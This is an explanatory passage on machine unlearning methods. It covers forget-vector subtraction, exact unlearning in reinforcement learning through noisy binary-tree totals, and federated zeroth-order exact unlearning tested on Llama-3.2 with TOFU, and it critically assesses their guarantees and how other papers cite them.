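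Model State Arithmetic, a method developed at the University of Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, does try to remove such data. It uses the checkpoints that developers routinely save during training. According to the University of Maryland, researchers take a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the unwanted data, train it briefly on that data, and record how the weights change. They then subtract this change, the "forget vector", from the final model. In tests on the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, the method removed fictional biographies and copyrighted books while the model kept its reasoning and conversational abilities. It worked even with checkpoints from very early in training.

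This evidence is experimental. The University of Maryland mentions no formal guarantee, and the design alone does not provide one. The forget vector measures how the data would change an early model, but in the actual training run, every later step also depended on the changed weights. Subtracting a single vector does not generally undo these later effects. The method may still help prevent unwanted outputs, which exact unlearning does not promise to do, but success on these benchmarks cannot show that the final model has the same distribution as a retrained one.

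### Extensions and citations of Arora's work

Arora has extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and observing rewards. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that recommends products to one user after another. The system counts how often each recommendation in each situation led to each result. It learns from the past only through these running totals, so the method only needs to add noise to the totals.

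The algorithm stores the totals in a binary tree. For example, the total for the first seven users is the sum of a block of four users, a block of two and a single user, each with its own noise. One user affects only about $\log_2 T$ blocks, where $T$ is now the number of users, or about 20 blocks for a million users. To delete someone, the algorithm substitutes a dummy user and tests in each affected block whether the old noisy total is still plausible. The chance of a rerun is at most about $\rho\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$, so keeping it to 1% with a million users requires ρ to be about 0.0016. The noise also reduces the reward, in proportion to $1/\rho$, but this loss barely grows with the number of users. The reward lost through ordinary learning grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the noise matters little in a long enough run.

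The theorems cover only systems with finitely many situations and actions, and the stored state grows in proportion to the number of users. A rerun also requires knowing how later users would have responded to the different recommendations a corrected system might have made. Nguyen-Tang and Arora define a user's data as the responses to every possible series of recommendations, but a real shop only has responses to the recommendations it made. It could use the algorithm when all the tests succeed, but would need a simulator or new users for the occasional rerun.

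Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that organisations training large-scale models may prefer exact unlearning, because it is hard to choose a safe approximation parameter and the consequences could be catastrophic if even one person shows that their data remains in a deployed model. They also mention deleting copyrighted content as a use of unlearning. These are reasonable grounds for wanting exact unlearning, but they don't make it computationally practical for a language model, and the paper's theorems don't cover language models.

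Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) test language models in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization*. They study federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device nudges the weights in a random direction and checks how the loss changes, instead of computing gradients. The algorithm can therefore save each step as a few numbers and the random seeds that generate the directions, rather than as billions of weights. It has two versions, which otherwise closely follow the sampling and noisy algorithms of 2021, and Yin and colleagues prove that both are exact. In the experiments, the noisy version adds noise to just 32 numbers per local step, and the ratio of noise to signal in these numbers does not grow with the size of the model.

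Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion weights on TOFU, then processed a series of deletion requests. On the larger model, the sampling version took 22.5% less time than retraining, and the noisy version took 56.1% less. On CIFAR-10, the savings were 2.2% and 12.4%, and the trained networks classified only about 20% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. These results show that exact deletion can save time when fine-tuning a language model, but the deletions did not cover Llama's original training data.

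The theory doesn't predict the savings on TOFU. The benchmark has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, so each of the 100 simulated devices had about 40. With so little data per device, Yin and colleagues' formula for a sufficient noise level gives a standard deviation of about 27 even for ρ = 1, which means no stability at all. They used 10 and 20. Their proof of exactness doesn't depend on the noise level, so using less noise affects only the guarantee on running time.

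Papers that cite Arora's work only as background classify it in different ways. Some describe it as a link between unlearning and TV stability. This fits the theorems well, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora stress that algorithms without TV stability may allow exact unlearning by other means. Some list it beside retraining from scratch, which is accurate about the guarantee but leaves out that the algorithms avoid most of the retraining. Others count it among the privacy techniques that guarantee a model close to a retrained one. This description fits the approximate method in the 2021 appendix but is misleading for the main algorithms, which match retraining exactly.
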